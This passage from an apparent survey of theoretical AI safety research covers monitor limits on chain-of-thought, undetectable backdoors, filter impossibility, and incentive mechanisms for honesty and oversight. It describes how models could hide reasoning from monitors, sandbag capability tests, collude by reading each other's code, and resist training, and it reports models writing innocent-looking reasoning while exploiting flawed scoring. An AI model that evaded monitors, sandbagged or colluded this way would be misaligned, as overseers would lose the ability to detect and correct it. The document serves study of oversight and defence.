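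This test can expose even a perfectly secure code, because a hidden message has to change somebody's behaviour to be useful. But Anwar and colleagues prove that the test can miss some messages. For any finite list of audit tasks, some hidden message gives its reader no advantage on those tasks but helps with a task outside the list. A message can also be useless during the audit but useful later, if the auditor leaves out some fact that the model will have in real use. Anwar and colleagues therefore advise auditors to reproduce real-use conditions as closely as they can.

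According to the same paper, Anthropic is the only leading developer that has publicly reported testing for encoded reasoning. It has one model paraphrase another's reasoning, trains a base model on each version and compares the results. Worse results from the paraphrase suggest that the original wording carried extra information, but they could also mean that the paraphrase dropped some ordinary reasoning. Equal results are also inconclusive, since the base model may have failed to learn the encoding.

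#### How much a monitor can gain

A different team, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, put an upper limit on what a monitor can gain by reading the reasoning. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and Y the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether the finished code cheats. The mutual information I(Y;Z|X) is the average amount by which reading Z reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X. The best possible monitor's gain in accuracy, δ, satisfies

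0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X)).

If a model's reasoning carries 0.02 nats of information about cheating, a perfect monitor that reads it can be at most 20 percentage points more accurate than one that sees only the prompt. If the reasoning carries no information about cheating, reading it doesn't help the monitor detect cheating.

If a model can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, that reasoning must carry information about the answer, but it need not carry any about the property being monitored. For example, it might reveal which algorithm a program will use without revealing whether the program cheats. The theory therefore only partly supports some researchers' hope that hard tasks are safer to monitor.

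Real monitors also fall short of the best possible one. The paper bounds the shortfall by √(2(G + E)), where G measures how badly the monitor predicts the model's output from the model's reasoning, and E measures how badly it judges the output itself. G is zero if a model monitors its own reasoning. This could explain an earlier finding that a model trained to reason in a cipher was the best monitor of its own reasoning. Developers would still need the model to report honestly, and a model that hid its reasoning on purpose might not.

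The amount of information in the reasoning depends on training, so developers can try to increase it. In one experiment, a model trained under a monitor learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while exploiting a flaw in how mathematics problems were scored. Adding a reward for reasoning that was informative about the answer reduced this behaviour.

These theorems all set limits on what a monitor can do, and none sets an upper limit on how much an AI system can hide. How much a system can encode in natural language and how far paraphrasing can prevent it are both still on UK AISI's list of open problems.

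### Backdoors that inspection can't find

A bank might pay an outside company to train a model for approving loans, and the company might keep a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, call such a backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. The bank is in much the same position as Eve, except that Eve had unlimited time for her test. Restricting tests to polynomial time allows cryptography to hide things.

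The strength of the result depends on how much access the bank has to the model. If the bank can only query it, the company can plant a backdoor in any model, provided a secure digital signature scheme exists. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the original and altered models disagree, so accuracy tests won't reveal the backdoor. These backdoors can also survive further training by the bank.

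If the bank can read all the weights and the training data, the proofs cover only two simple kinds of network. In both cases, the company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof for networks built from random Fourier features, which pass the data through cosine functions with random settings, assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. That problem is at least as hard as the worst cases of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof for networks with a single hidden layer assumes that it is hard to find a tightly connected group of points planted among randomly connected ones.

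The theorem also creates a problem for certifying that a classifier is robust, meaning that no tiny change to an input can alter its answer. Even if researchers invented a perfect method for training robust classifiers, a dishonest company could supply a classifier in which every input had some tiny change that would alter the answer, and no efficient inspector could distinguish it from a robust one.

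Later work extends the result to other networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers networks that a developer has deliberately scrambled to make their code unreadable. This case is less worrying because a cautious buyer could refuse a scrambled model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result about detection for a large class of deep networks. Models with and without the backdoor follow almost the same probability distribution, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart.

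This is a step towards the more general method that UK AISI had asked for, but the backdoor gives a different kind of control. For any input, the key holder can find a very different one that produces almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this efficiently.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender may not have to find a backdoor in advance. It could wait for each input and ask whether that input is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

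1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance selects a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class, which must differ from f on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the second function with the trigger, and has to say which.

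The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the honest and altered functions perfectly symmetrical, and no defence would work.

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Learning theorists use the same number to calculate how much data a learner needs. The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. It repeatedly learns a function from a small sample of the suspect function's outputs, then checks whether most of the learned functions match the suspect function's output on the new input. A backdoor that affects very few inputs rarely appears in the samples, so the learned functions usually give the output that the suspect function would give without the backdoor.

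The constants in the proof imply that the defender fails at most about 0.15% of the time when the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. If a large network's VC dimension were ten billion, the same guarantee would cover only backdoors that affected far fewer than one input in ten billion.

The results change when computing power is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defender can protect any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. Defence can also be easier than learning. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender only has to check whether the input led to an unusually long series. But under two assumptions, no efficient defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The first is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute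 but hard to reverse. The second is that programmers can scramble a program so that its code doesn't reveal which of several equivalent programs it came from. UK AISI considers finding a natural class that is easy to defend but hard to learn a central challenge.

#### How the backdoor got in

An attacker who can only mislabel training examples has much less power than one who can edit the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this. If training on mislabelled examples installs a rule for recognising triggers, that training is a way to learn the rule. A defender with as many correctly labelled examples could run the same training and recover the rule. So if a rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, nobody can install it by mislabelling examples.

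Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a learnable rule, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's copies of the rule were 85–93% accurate. With a rule that ordinary training cannot learn, neither did better than chance. The theorem does not cover the known cryptographic backdoors, because their designers tamper directly with the weights or the random numbers.

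The hard part for the defender is getting representative examples of triggers. When Kaneko's defender had to find them by probing the model, it did well with simple rules, but with the most complicated rule most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. If a model developed a bad tendency on its own, perhaps nobody has any examples.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) defends against backdoors without first detecting them, using a technique that computer scientists developed in the 1980s to correct faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers on a clock face with n hours, but gives wrong results for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The u cancels out. Each of the three additions fails about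 15% of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. The most common answer over many repeats is therefore almost always right, even though the user never learns which inputs were faulty.

Goldwasser and colleagues use random questions in a similar way to clean up a model's answers. They guarantee that the cleaned model will be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. Their method assumes nothing about the supplier's model that the user can't check, and it doesn't require access to the model's weights.

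These methods of removing backdoors have to assume something about the correct answers, because no method of this kind can work for every distribution of data. One method removes every backdoor if the correct answers nearly follow a function of a fairly simple type, such as a shallow decision tree. Methods that need less computation remove a backdoor's effect from one answer at a time if the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody has shown that honest advice or safe computer code has a structure this simple. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

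In 2025 work that UK AISI recommends to researchers studying backdoors, Gluch and Goldwasser compared two responses to a malicious input. The defender can detect it and refuse to answer, or mitigate it by giving a good answer anyway. They proved that the two are equivalent for classification. For example, a defender who can recover the right label can compare it with the model's label and raise an alarm if they differ. This comparison doesn't work for tasks such as writing, where many outputs are acceptable. Under several cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser constructed generative tasks for which mitigation is possible but detection isn't. So a developer who can't find a way to detect malicious inputs still has reason to look for a way to mitigate them.

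### Filters outside the model

Developers often surround a model with filters, which are faster programs that block dangerous requests or answers. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that no such filter is guaranteed to work with every model. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, cryptographic puzzles that nobody can solve in less than a set amount of computing time. Ball and colleagues consider a faster filter the realistic case, because one as powerful as the model would be expensive and would need aligning too.

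If a model cooperates with malicious users, every polynomial-time filter can fail, even one that uses more computing time than the model. When the model and the users share a secret key, the proof only has to assume that one-way functions exist, which is a weaker assumption than the existence of time-lock puzzles.

Filtering a model's answers also has limits. Ball and colleagues show that a model can produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Their proof uses a standard of harm that neither the model nor the filter has access to. The result is therefore more relevant to harm that is hard to foresee, such as a complicated business plan that subtly excludes certain customers, than to obvious harm, such as a recipe for a bomb.

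Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model. They apply this to a proposal by Bengio and colleagues to guard AI agents with a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but pursues no goals. Bengio's team accepts that the guard must be as intelligent as the agent. Ball's team asks why anyone would then use the untrusted agent. One answer may be that people want a system that can act, while the guard only gives judgements.

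The conclusion is broader than the theorems, which show only that some models defeat every filter of a given kind. Ball and colleagues admit that their main example behaves in a contrived way, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks, as in 2016, when thieves stole over $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once seemed purely theoretical. This is a good reason to take the theorem seriously where skilled attackers are looking for weaknesses. A filter may still stop most harmful prompts to an ordinary model, but a developer can't guarantee safety on the basis of the filter alone.

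### How to read an impossibility result

Each of these impossibility results shows that there is some system that no inspector of a given type can catch. This is the worst case, and it arises only if somebody builds such a system. A regulator who can't rely on inspecting the weights could ask for evidence about how the supplier trained the model.

The supplier could provide such evidence by proving that it ran the agreed training algorithm using random numbers from the buyer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested this in 2022 but noted that the proof would take the supplier considerably more work than the training alone. The proof also wouldn't help a buyer who depended on the supplier to decide how to train the model.

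None of the theorems shows that ordinary training would produce the systems they describe. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for a model that behaves well only while it recognises signs of training. They think training is unlikely to produce anything like their scrambled circuits, but much more plausibly could produce a network that is hard to read in a looser sense. The developer of such a network has its training data and a record of its training, which might reveal what is hard to find in the finished weights. In Christiano and colleagues' construction, a defender who had the attacker's original key could find the trigger easily.

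UK AISI has similar doubts about steganography. Cryptographically strong methods usually need much longer chains of computation than a language model performs internally, and it is unclear whether a network could learn them or whether training would reward it for doing so. But a model may not need strong methods to get past a weak monitor, and UK AISI cites experiments in which models developed ciphers spontaneously.

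The distinction between deliberate design and ordinary training could also become less reassuring if AI systems help to train their successors. Such a system may have the same access to weights and random numbers as the dishonest company in the theorems. It could then plant a backdoor on purpose, even if training would never produce one by accident.

The theorems also depend on hardness assumptions. If one proved false, any theorem that relied on it would no longer rule out detection, and the method that broke the assumption might even help inspectors find backdoors. Such assumptions have failed before. In 2022 Castryck and Decru, in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, broke SIKE, a candidate US standard for agreeing on secret keys that was meant to resist quantum computers. Its designers acknowledged that it was insecure.

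The attack on SIKE does not affect the backdoor theorems, because they rest on different assumptions. SIKE's security depended on the difficulty of finding certain maps, called isogenies, between elliptic curves. The theorems about fully visible networks use continuous learning with errors or the planted group of points, and the theorem about models that a buyer can only query needs a secure signature scheme, which SIKE was not. The attack does weaken one common reason for trusting such assumptions, which is that experts have tried and failed to break them. The method behind SIKE had been public since 2011, yet the attack took about an hour on a single processor core.

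## Can incentives make a strategic AI honest? Results from game theory

An overseer who can't check everything an AI system claims, or find everything it hides, could still try to give it an incentive to be honest. Economists study this problem with the principal-agent model, in which a principal relies on an agent who knows more and may want something else. For example, a homeowner relies on a builder who knows whether the roof needs replacing and would like a bigger bill. The homeowner also can't see how carefully the builder works. The model assumes that the agent does whatever best serves its own aims under the rules, so the principal's task is to choose the rules.

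In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) treat an AI's "preferences" as whatever its behaviour consistently favours, so their model doesn't require the AI to have feelings or conscious desires. They compare themselves to an auctioneer, who can raise money without knowing how the bidders' brains work. *Alignment as Equilibrium Design* starts from Gary Becker's model of the rational offender, who breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If an overseer catches one violation in 100, the penalty must exceed 1,000 to deter a violation worth 10 to the AI.

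### What a biased adviser will reveal

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and the receiver can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a biased adviser will reveal through such messages. In the standard example, the adviser knows a number θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver hears the adviser's message and chooses an action a. She wants a to equal θ and loses (a − θ)², while the adviser wants a to equal θ + b and loses (a − θ − b)². The adviser might be an AI that knows how much computing power a project needs (θ) and always wants it to get slightly more (θ + b).

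This AI can't credibly report the exact figure, because it would add b to every report if the receiver believed them. Sobel and Crawford proved that the adviser in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains θ. The number of intervals, N, must satisfy 2N(N − 1)b < 1. When b is 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the AI can send at most three distinct messages. They mean roughly "0 to 0.13", "0.13 to 0.47" and "0.47 to 1", and the receiver responds with the midpoints, 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. When θ is at the first boundary, the AI wants an action of about 0.18, halfway between 0.07 and 0.30, so it gains nothing by sending the wrong message. The higher intervals are wider because the AI is tempted to exaggerate, which makes high claims less informative.

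When b is 0.25, the left side for two intervals is exactly 1, which is too large, so only one message is left and the advice is worthless. Even when informative messages are possible, there is always another equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the adviser. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare contrasts partly credible advice with a job interview, in which every applicant claims to be a good employee.

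The receiver may do better to let a biased AI act than to ask for its advice. With b = 0.25, she loses 0.083 on average if she ignores the AI and always chooses 0.5. If she lets the AI choose, she loses b², or 0.0625. If she lets it choose any action up to 0.75, she loses only about 0.042. These figures apply only if she knows the AI's bias and no action within its reach is catastrophic.

An AI could also influence people without making a false statement, by choosing what evidence they see. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate but must by law report the full result. The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict 30% if the investigation were perfect.

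The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the model assumes that the judge convicts in that case. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and understands what the prosecutor is doing. She is right in 70 cases out of 100, no more than if she had acquitted everyone.

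The judge could protect herself by committing to a stricter standard. If she convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the prosecutor would choose a far more accurate investigation, which would incriminate the 30 guilty defendants and about three innocent ones. She would be right in about 97 cases. The commitment has to be firm, because a judge who cared only about the case in front of her would still convict when guilt was 60% likely. Similarly, a developer could decide before testing starts how strong the evidence for releasing a model must be.

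The prosecutor's example fits an AI that designs tests whose results people can verify, while cheap talk fits one whose claims nobody can check. In the cheap-talk example, a smaller bias allows more messages. But Kamenica and Gentzkow found that when the sender chooses the evidence, the receiver can learn less when the two sides agree more closely. UK AISI asks whether limiting the form of an AI's messages could force a manipulative system to reveal more, and how biased debaters would choose what to reveal.

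### Paying for results

People also want AI systems to act for them, which requires rewarding good actions. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) explains why linear contracts do this well when an employer doesn't know everything a worker can do. The employer in the paper judges each contract by its worst possible result. Suppose her contract pays the worker a third of the output, and an action she knows about would give him 400 after his costs. He will choose a different action only if it gives him at least 400. She receives twice what she pays him, so she gets at least 800 on average whatever he does.

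No other type of contract gives a better guarantee. If the known job produces y at a cost of c to the worker, the employer should pay him a fraction √(c/y) of the output, which guarantees her (√y − √c)². For a job that produces 1,600 at a cost of 400, the best share is a half and the guarantee is 400. Suppose she instead pays a bonus of 800 for any output of 1,000 or more. The worker might know a free trick that produces exactly 1,000 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise. The trick would earn him slightly more than the 400 he would make from the job, and leave her with about 100. With a half share, the trick would earn him only about 250, so he would do the job.

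The guarantee depends on how bad the worst output can be. Carroll sets it at zero and doesn't allow the employer to fine the worker. If sabotage could cost her 1 million, pay under the best contract would still rise in a straight line with output, but starting from the new worst case. For the same job, Carroll's formula has her pay about 20,000 for work worth 1,600, so that the worker has something to lose. Even then, it guarantees only that her average loss won't exceed about 38,000, so she would do better not to hire him. Carroll also warns that the model doesn't suit cases where the worker could gain a great deal from a bad action, such as stealing all the output. An AI with conflicting aims might be able to do enormous damage and benefit from it.

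Even without sabotage, the principal has to describe what she wants. In 2018 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, compared an AI's reward function to an incomplete contract, one that doesn't cover every circumstance. A mover whose contract rewards speed will still walk round a vase, because custom and the courts supply the terms his contract leaves out. A robot rewarded only for speed has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems would need some way to learn and apply such unwritten terms.

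Bergemann and colleagues relate this to what the overseer can measure. She can reward the right action in every case if she can measure both the AI's action and the circumstances exactly, but rewards are useless if she can measure neither. If her measurements are only approximate, she can't distinguish some good actions from some bad ones, so an AI that writes software might earn the same reward for hiding a fault as for fixing it.

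### Letting a person switch the AI off

Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at Berkeley had earlier described the off-switch game, in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. The robot wants whatever the person wants but isn't sure that its planned action is right. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is true and stops the action only when it is harmful, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore waits, and it has no reason to disable its off switch.

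In general, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), where U is the action's value to the person, which is never less than the value of acting or of switching off. The advantage disappears if the person is unreliable or the robot is too confident. In the example, the robot would stop waiting if the person decided wrongly more than 40% of the time. A robot that was 95% sure of its action would wait only if the person was wrong less than 5% of the time.

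The most important assumption is that the robot's only aim is to serve the person. A robot that had learned a different aim in training would have no use for the person's knowledge of U, and being stopped would set back its own aim. The game therefore gives developers a reason to build AI systems that are uncertain about what people want, but it doesn't help with a system whose aims already conflict with theirs.

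### Tests that an AI can fail on purpose

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have policies that require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. This could give a model a reason to sandbag, which means to do badly on a test deliberately. UK AISI is funding Bergemann and colleagues to study such problems, and the first results appeared in September 2026. Their theory relies on the fact that a system can fail a test on purpose but can't pass one that is beyond its abilities.

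In their sandbagging example, θ and the AI's bias b work as they do in cheap talk, but the AI acts instead of advising. The developer can cap its actions, for example with a spending limit, and the best cap for an AI with a known bias is 1 − b. Suppose the more capable of two systems has a bias of 0.1 and the less capable one has a bias of 0.3. The developer would like to cap them at 0.9 and 0.7, and she can do this with a test, because the weaker system can't pass it and the stronger one has no reason to fail. She then does as well as if she had known everything about both systems.

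Suppose the more capable system is the more biased one. It would fail the test on purpose to get the looser cap, so the test is useless and the developer can't do better than give both systems the same cap. If the two are equally likely and both can reach it, the best cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, or about 0.78. The value of capability tests depends on whether more capable models tend to be better or worse aligned, which no theorem can settle. Carroll found that offering a choice of contracts didn't improve the employer's worst-case guarantee, but tests can help here because a weaker system can't fake a pass and the developer knows how bias varies with capability.

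The same framework can be used to estimate the value of understanding AI systems. It treats a training process as a distribution of possible biases, with a mean and a variance. A lower variance means the developer can better predict how biased her system will be. Reducing either the mean or the variance makes reducing the other more valuable, because a less biased system receives more freedom and predictability makes that freedom safer. But if the average bias is high and the variance is already large, a little more variance can help slightly, because it raises the chance of getting a nearly unbiased system while the cap limits what a very biased one can do. This benefit depends on the cap working and on no permitted action being disastrous.

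### AI systems that check each other

Two AI systems may know things about each other that people don't. Bergemann and colleagues show how to use this in an example that could apply to software review. Two systems examine a program that is equally likely to be sound or faulty. Neither finds a fault if the program is sound, but if it is faulty, exactly one of them, at random, finds the fault. The developer wants them to approve only sound programs, but each prefers to approve everything. She can't judge the program herself, so she scores each system's report by how well it predicts the other's.

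A system that has found a fault knows that the other hasn't, while one that has found nothing assigns a probability of 2/3 to the other having found nothing either. The developer treats each report as the corresponding prediction about the other system and applies a quadratic score, which is highest on average when the prediction matches the system's belief. A system that found a fault scores 1 by reporting it and 7/9 by hiding it. A system that found nothing scores 5/9 on average if it is honest and 1/3 if it invents a fault. Honesty therefore gains 2/9 in both cases. A further payment cancels each system's preference for approval, and the developer forbids any action that doesn't follow from the reports.

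Bergemann and colleagues prove that this approach can produce any behaviour the systems are capable of, provided that systems with different abilities or aims also have different beliefs about each other. The designer has to know those beliefs, and the rewards have to be large enough to outweigh anything else the AI wants. They argue that rewards for an AI can be free and unlimited. Although a developer can enter any number into a training program, a larger number won't necessarily outweigh the aims the AI has already acquired. Bergemann and colleagues call their result a benchmark.

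Scoring predictions can also backfire when a prediction changes the event it describes. An AI rewarded for accurate forecasts could earn its reward by predicting a bank run, because the prediction itself could frighten customers into withdrawing their money. UK AISI's list of open questions includes what to reward in such cases.

Another mechanism from Bergemann and colleagues uses two systems with opposing biases. Each system chooses an action, and the rewards depend on the difference between the two actions. At equilibrium, this difference reveals both biases and the rewards cancel them, so the designer can bring both actions as close to the right one as they wish. This works only if the designer knows a formula for calculating one system's bias from the other's. Bergemann and colleagues concede that real biases may not be linked in this way, and leave that case open.

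#### A weak monitor with a bias of its own

Developers often use a weaker, more trusted model to supervise a stronger one. In Bergemann and colleagues' version, the monitor can see the stronger system's bias but can't do its task, and the monitor has a bias of its own. The developer decides how much power to give the monitor. It could be allowed only to approve the stronger system or replace its action with a fixed one, or it could choose which actions to permit or set the rewards.

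Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the stronger system's bias is either 0 or 0.3. According to the paper's formulas, if the chance that the stronger system's bias is 0.3 is below about 9%, the developer should only let the monitor approve or reject. Between about 9% and 12%, she should let the monitor choose the permitted actions, and above that, she should let it set the rewards. Giving the monitor more power lets it correct more of the stronger system's bias but also impose more of its own.

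Bergemann and colleagues also construct a menu of rewards from which the monitor will choose the right one, even if the developer knows only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. If the monitor misreports the stronger system's bias, the reward sometimes tempts that system to take an extreme action, such as 1.8 when the right answer lies between 0 and 1. The monitor dislikes this outcome too, so it reports the truth.

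This menu would be dangerous if the monitor made mistakes. If an honest monitor underestimated the stronger system's bias by 0.1 and chose a reward to match, that system would take the extreme action about 10% of the time. The developer would then lose about 0.081 on average, almost as much as the 0.083 she would lose by always choosing 0.5 without any AI. The theorem assumes that the monitor sees the bias exactly, and real monitors of models' written reasoning are much less accurate.

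### Agents that read each other's code

Suppose two AI systems have each taken a forbidden shortcut, and each has to review the other's work. If both stay silent, each gets a payoff of 3. If both report the other's shortcut, each gets 1. If only one reports, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each system does better by reporting, so the only equilibrium is for both to report. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the developer wants the players to betray each other.

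In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which players submit computer programs that can read each other's code before choosing. In the review example, both systems could submit the program "stay silent if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise report". Both then stay silent and each gets 3. If one system submits a different program, the other's program reports it, and the system that deviated gets at most 1. Mutual silence is therefore an equilibrium even if the systems meet only once.

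Raising the reward for a system that reports alone wouldn't work, even if it rose from 4 to 1,000. If a system changed its program, its partner would also report, so the system would still get only 1. The developer would have to give each system a reward of more than 3 when both report, or prevent them from reading each other's code.

Tennenholtz's program is fragile because one extra space in the code would end the cooperation. In 2022, Andrew Critch and colleagues studied more flexible programs. One type cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. With enough computing time, two such programs both find the proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that would be true if they were provable. Another type cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect.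 By the same theorem, two programs of this type defect against each other, even though their rule sounds friendlier. A developer therefore can't rely on intuition to judge which systems would collude.

Collusion could also defeat peer scoring. If both reviewers always reported finding nothing, each would score 7/9, or 0.78, compared with an average of 0.67 for honesty. They would also approve every faulty program. Ordinarily this agreement would collapse, because a reviewer whose partner never reports faults can score 1 by reporting a fault. But two reviewers that could read each other's code could sustain the agreement by returning to honest reports if either reviewer's code changed. Larger rewards wouldn't help, since they would increase the gain from collusion in the same proportion. Bergemann and colleagues prove only that honesty is one equilibrium and leave mechanisms that deter collusion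 for later work.

Two copies of the same language model may predict each other well without any proof, even though language models aren't short programs that another system could easily analyse. UK AISI notes that AI systems could also show each other parts of their code or written reasoning to make promises credible. The systems might also coordinate in unexpected ways without communicating, so UK AISI wants a precise definition of the independence that oversight methods need. Using models from different developers would make exact copies less likely, though similar training could still lead the models to coordinate. Brooks describes a Canadian project, led by Zhijing Jin, that aims to give provable guarantees for groups of AI agents.

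Readable code could also let people make binding agreements with an AI, if they could inspect its commitments as easily as another AI can. UK AISI asks how much agents should be able to observe about each other, and how much people should be able to observe about them, to encourage cooperation and discourage collusion.

### Goals and memories that developers can change

An employer usually has to work around her workers' preferences. An AI developer can use training to change the AI's preferences, which should make her task easier, but UK AISI points out that an AI that knows it is in training may want to avoid this change. In the cheap-talk example, an honest message affects only the receiver's action, but in training it might also reveal the AI's bias and lead the developer to remove it. The AI therefore has a further reason to hide its bias.

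Training can favour concealment even if the AI doesn't understand its situation. Bergemann and colleagues compare the process to evolution. If developers retrain a model whenever they detect misconduct, the misconduct that remains will tend to be the kind they can't detect. In one case, a model trained under a monitor learned to write innocent-looking reasoning.

Developers could also try to train an AI to care only about the near future. Such an AI would have little reason to gather power for later, but it might be less useful on long projects. UK AISI has asked economists to study this trade-off.

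A developer can also control what an AI remembers. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) considers a developer who can neither restrict a misaligned AI's options nor punish it, but can run it on simulated tasks and erase its memory after each one. The AI then never knows whether a task is a test or how many it has already done.

Suppose the AI gains 10 from misbehaving in real use and 1 from behaving well there, and the developer won't release it if it misbehaves in any test. If it could recognise tests, it would behave well in all of them and misbehave after release. If it can't, it has to misbehave with the same probability q every time. With N tests followed by one real task, its average gain is (1 − q)ᴺ(1 + 9q). The AI's best choice of q is about 44% with one test, 11% with four, and zero with nine or more.

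More generally, with enough tests the developer can screen out the misaligned AI or discipline its behaviour as effectively as she likes, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *A new paper on the economics of AI alignment* (2024). Screening still has some effect if the AI has partial information about whether a task is real. This matters because current models can often distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of real use. An AI that could always recognise real use would escape the mechanism completely, so the developer needs tests that are realistic as well as numerous.

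Forgetting may also help AI systems trade information and handle private data. A buyer can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) proposes that an AI buyer could inspect the information and commit to forgetting it if no sale followed. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of patients who might share their medical history with an AI only if it deleted the records of those found unsuitable. Both uses depend on proof that the AI has forgotten, which is hard to provide if the AI can store notes elsewhere.

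When UK AISI announced the grant to Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues, it described two threads in the project, "memory design" and how an AI's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. The first paper largely leaves both for later, since its models cover a single round of reports and actions. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), which cites that paper, deals with rules that operate over time.

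### Do language models play as the theory predicts?

Incentives can steer an AI reliably only if its choices are reasonably consistent. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which an OpenAI model's choices often passed economists' standard tests of consistency. They also cite Mazeika and colleagues, who found in 2025 that larger models' choices are more transitive, meaning that if a larger model prefers A to B and B to C, it is more likely to prefer A to C. But a model's preferences can change with the wording of the prompt, so a mechanism that works under one set of instructions may fail under another.

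Consistent choices don't guarantee that two models will reach the equilibrium a designer intends. In experiments that Elif Akata and colleagues published in 2025, language models repeatedly played simple games against each other. GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, though it never cooperated again after its partner defected once. It did worse in a game where the players prefer different options but both gain by alternating between them, because it didn't learn to alternate. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may coordinate more easily, which would help them collude as well as cooperate.

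In 2026 Qiu and colleagues tested peer scoring more directly, by scoring models' answers on how well they helped to predict other models' answers. According to Bergemann and colleagues, training on the best-scoring answers recovered most of the accuracy that a model had lost when it was trained to deceive. The method worked better when the participants were larger relative to the model that supplied the expected probabilities, which is encouraging for overseers weaker than the systems they judge. However, these models did not aim to collude, and the experiment used a weaker mechanism than the one in Bergemann and colleagues' theorem, which requires the designer to know what each system believes.

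The evidence on sandbagging also partly fits the theory. Models deliberately did worse on tests when experimenters told them that a high score would lead to restrictions or removal of the ability. Bergemann and colleagues cite work from 2026 which found that models can also resist training by not trying the behaviour it is meant to reinforce. But a model can respond to incentives without having a plan. Singh and colleagues found in 2026 that when coding agents exploited flaws in their tasks, their written reasoning often contained no explicit intention to deceive. A mechanism that relies on an AI to work out its best strategy might have little effect on such a system unless training had already rewarded the behaviour the designer wants.

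## Do the theorems apply to trained neural networks?

Theorems about debate and incentives describe what AI systems do when they play a game well. They don't establish whether training produces such systems. Most researchers who study that question run experiments to check the theorems' assumptions on real models. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, would rather calculate a network's behaviour from its weights. If this worked, researchers would not have to assume that the network plays any game well.

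### What a theorem adds to the debate safety case

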